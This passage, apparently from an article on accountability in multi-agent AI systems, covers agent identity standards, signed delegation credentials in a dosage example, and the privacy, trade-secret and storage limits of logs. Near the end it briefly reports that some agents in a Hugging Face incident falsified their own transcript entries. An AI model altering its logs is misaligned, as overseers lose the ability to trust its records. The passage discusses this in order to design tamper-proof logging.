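A log entry that attributes an agent to someone is useful only if the agent really was theirs. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Srinivasan, agent identity and authentication are a core research priority of the initiative, and a NIST concept paper describes how existing standards for managing identity could be adapted to systems with several agents.

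One way to do this would be with signed digital credentials, which software can check for forgery. In the dosage case, they could work as follows:

1. D gives X's orchestrator a credential that allows it to prepare one prescription.
2. The orchestrator gives Y's agent a narrower credential, which allows it to read the customer's weight and calculate a dose during the next ten minutes.
3. Y's agent shows this credential to Z's tool, together with proof of its own identity.
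4. Z's tool checks the signatures, returns the weight and records the chain from D to X to Y.

An investigator could then see who had asked for the weight and on whose authority, and Y's agent could not use the credential to change the order. But the credential would not ensure that the agent read the unit correctly, and a valid signature would not prove that Y had tested the agent for medical use. The record would also stop at any company that did not use the standard.

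NIST's work is at an early stage and does not require companies to use such credentials. Srinivasan also mentions Singapore's January 2026 framework for governing agents and a World Wide Web Consortium group that is working on open standards for agent identity. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already provide common formats for communication. Srinivasan argues that without agent identity, none of these measures can trace a harmful action to the developer responsible, and that the law still does not require companies to use them.

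### Limits of the records

Complete records can conflict with privacy. The log of the dosage case contains the customer's weight and medicine, and possibly much of a medical history. Data protection law may require the companies to delete such information before the end of the six months for which the AI Act usually requires them to keep logs. They could encrypt the contents and store names separately, but leaving out the weight entirely would also hide the mistake.

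Trade secrets are another obstacle. X may not want competitors to see how its orchestrator selects agents, and Y may want to protect its agent's instructions. The European Union's liability directive allows courts to restrict access to documents and hearings or order redacted copies. These powers help once a case reaches court, but they do not make companies share their logs to prevent the next accident. The directive's disclosure rules also apply only to the parties in the case. If the customer sues X and Y, national law determines whether Z has to hand over its records.

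Storage would probably cost little. If D handles 10,000 orders a day, each with 30 handovers of 20 kilobytes, the logs grow by 6 gigabytes a day, or about 6.6 terabytes in three years. Securing sensitive data and agreeing on formats with many suppliers would take more work.

Logs can be incomplete or wrong. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified entries in their own transcripts, so companies need to record messages and tool calls with software the agents cannot change. Even an accurate log may not be enough to identify the cause, because both experts and language models often disagree about where a failure began. An investigator may have to run the system again with the unit corrected, which is impossible if Y has withdrawn that version of its agent.
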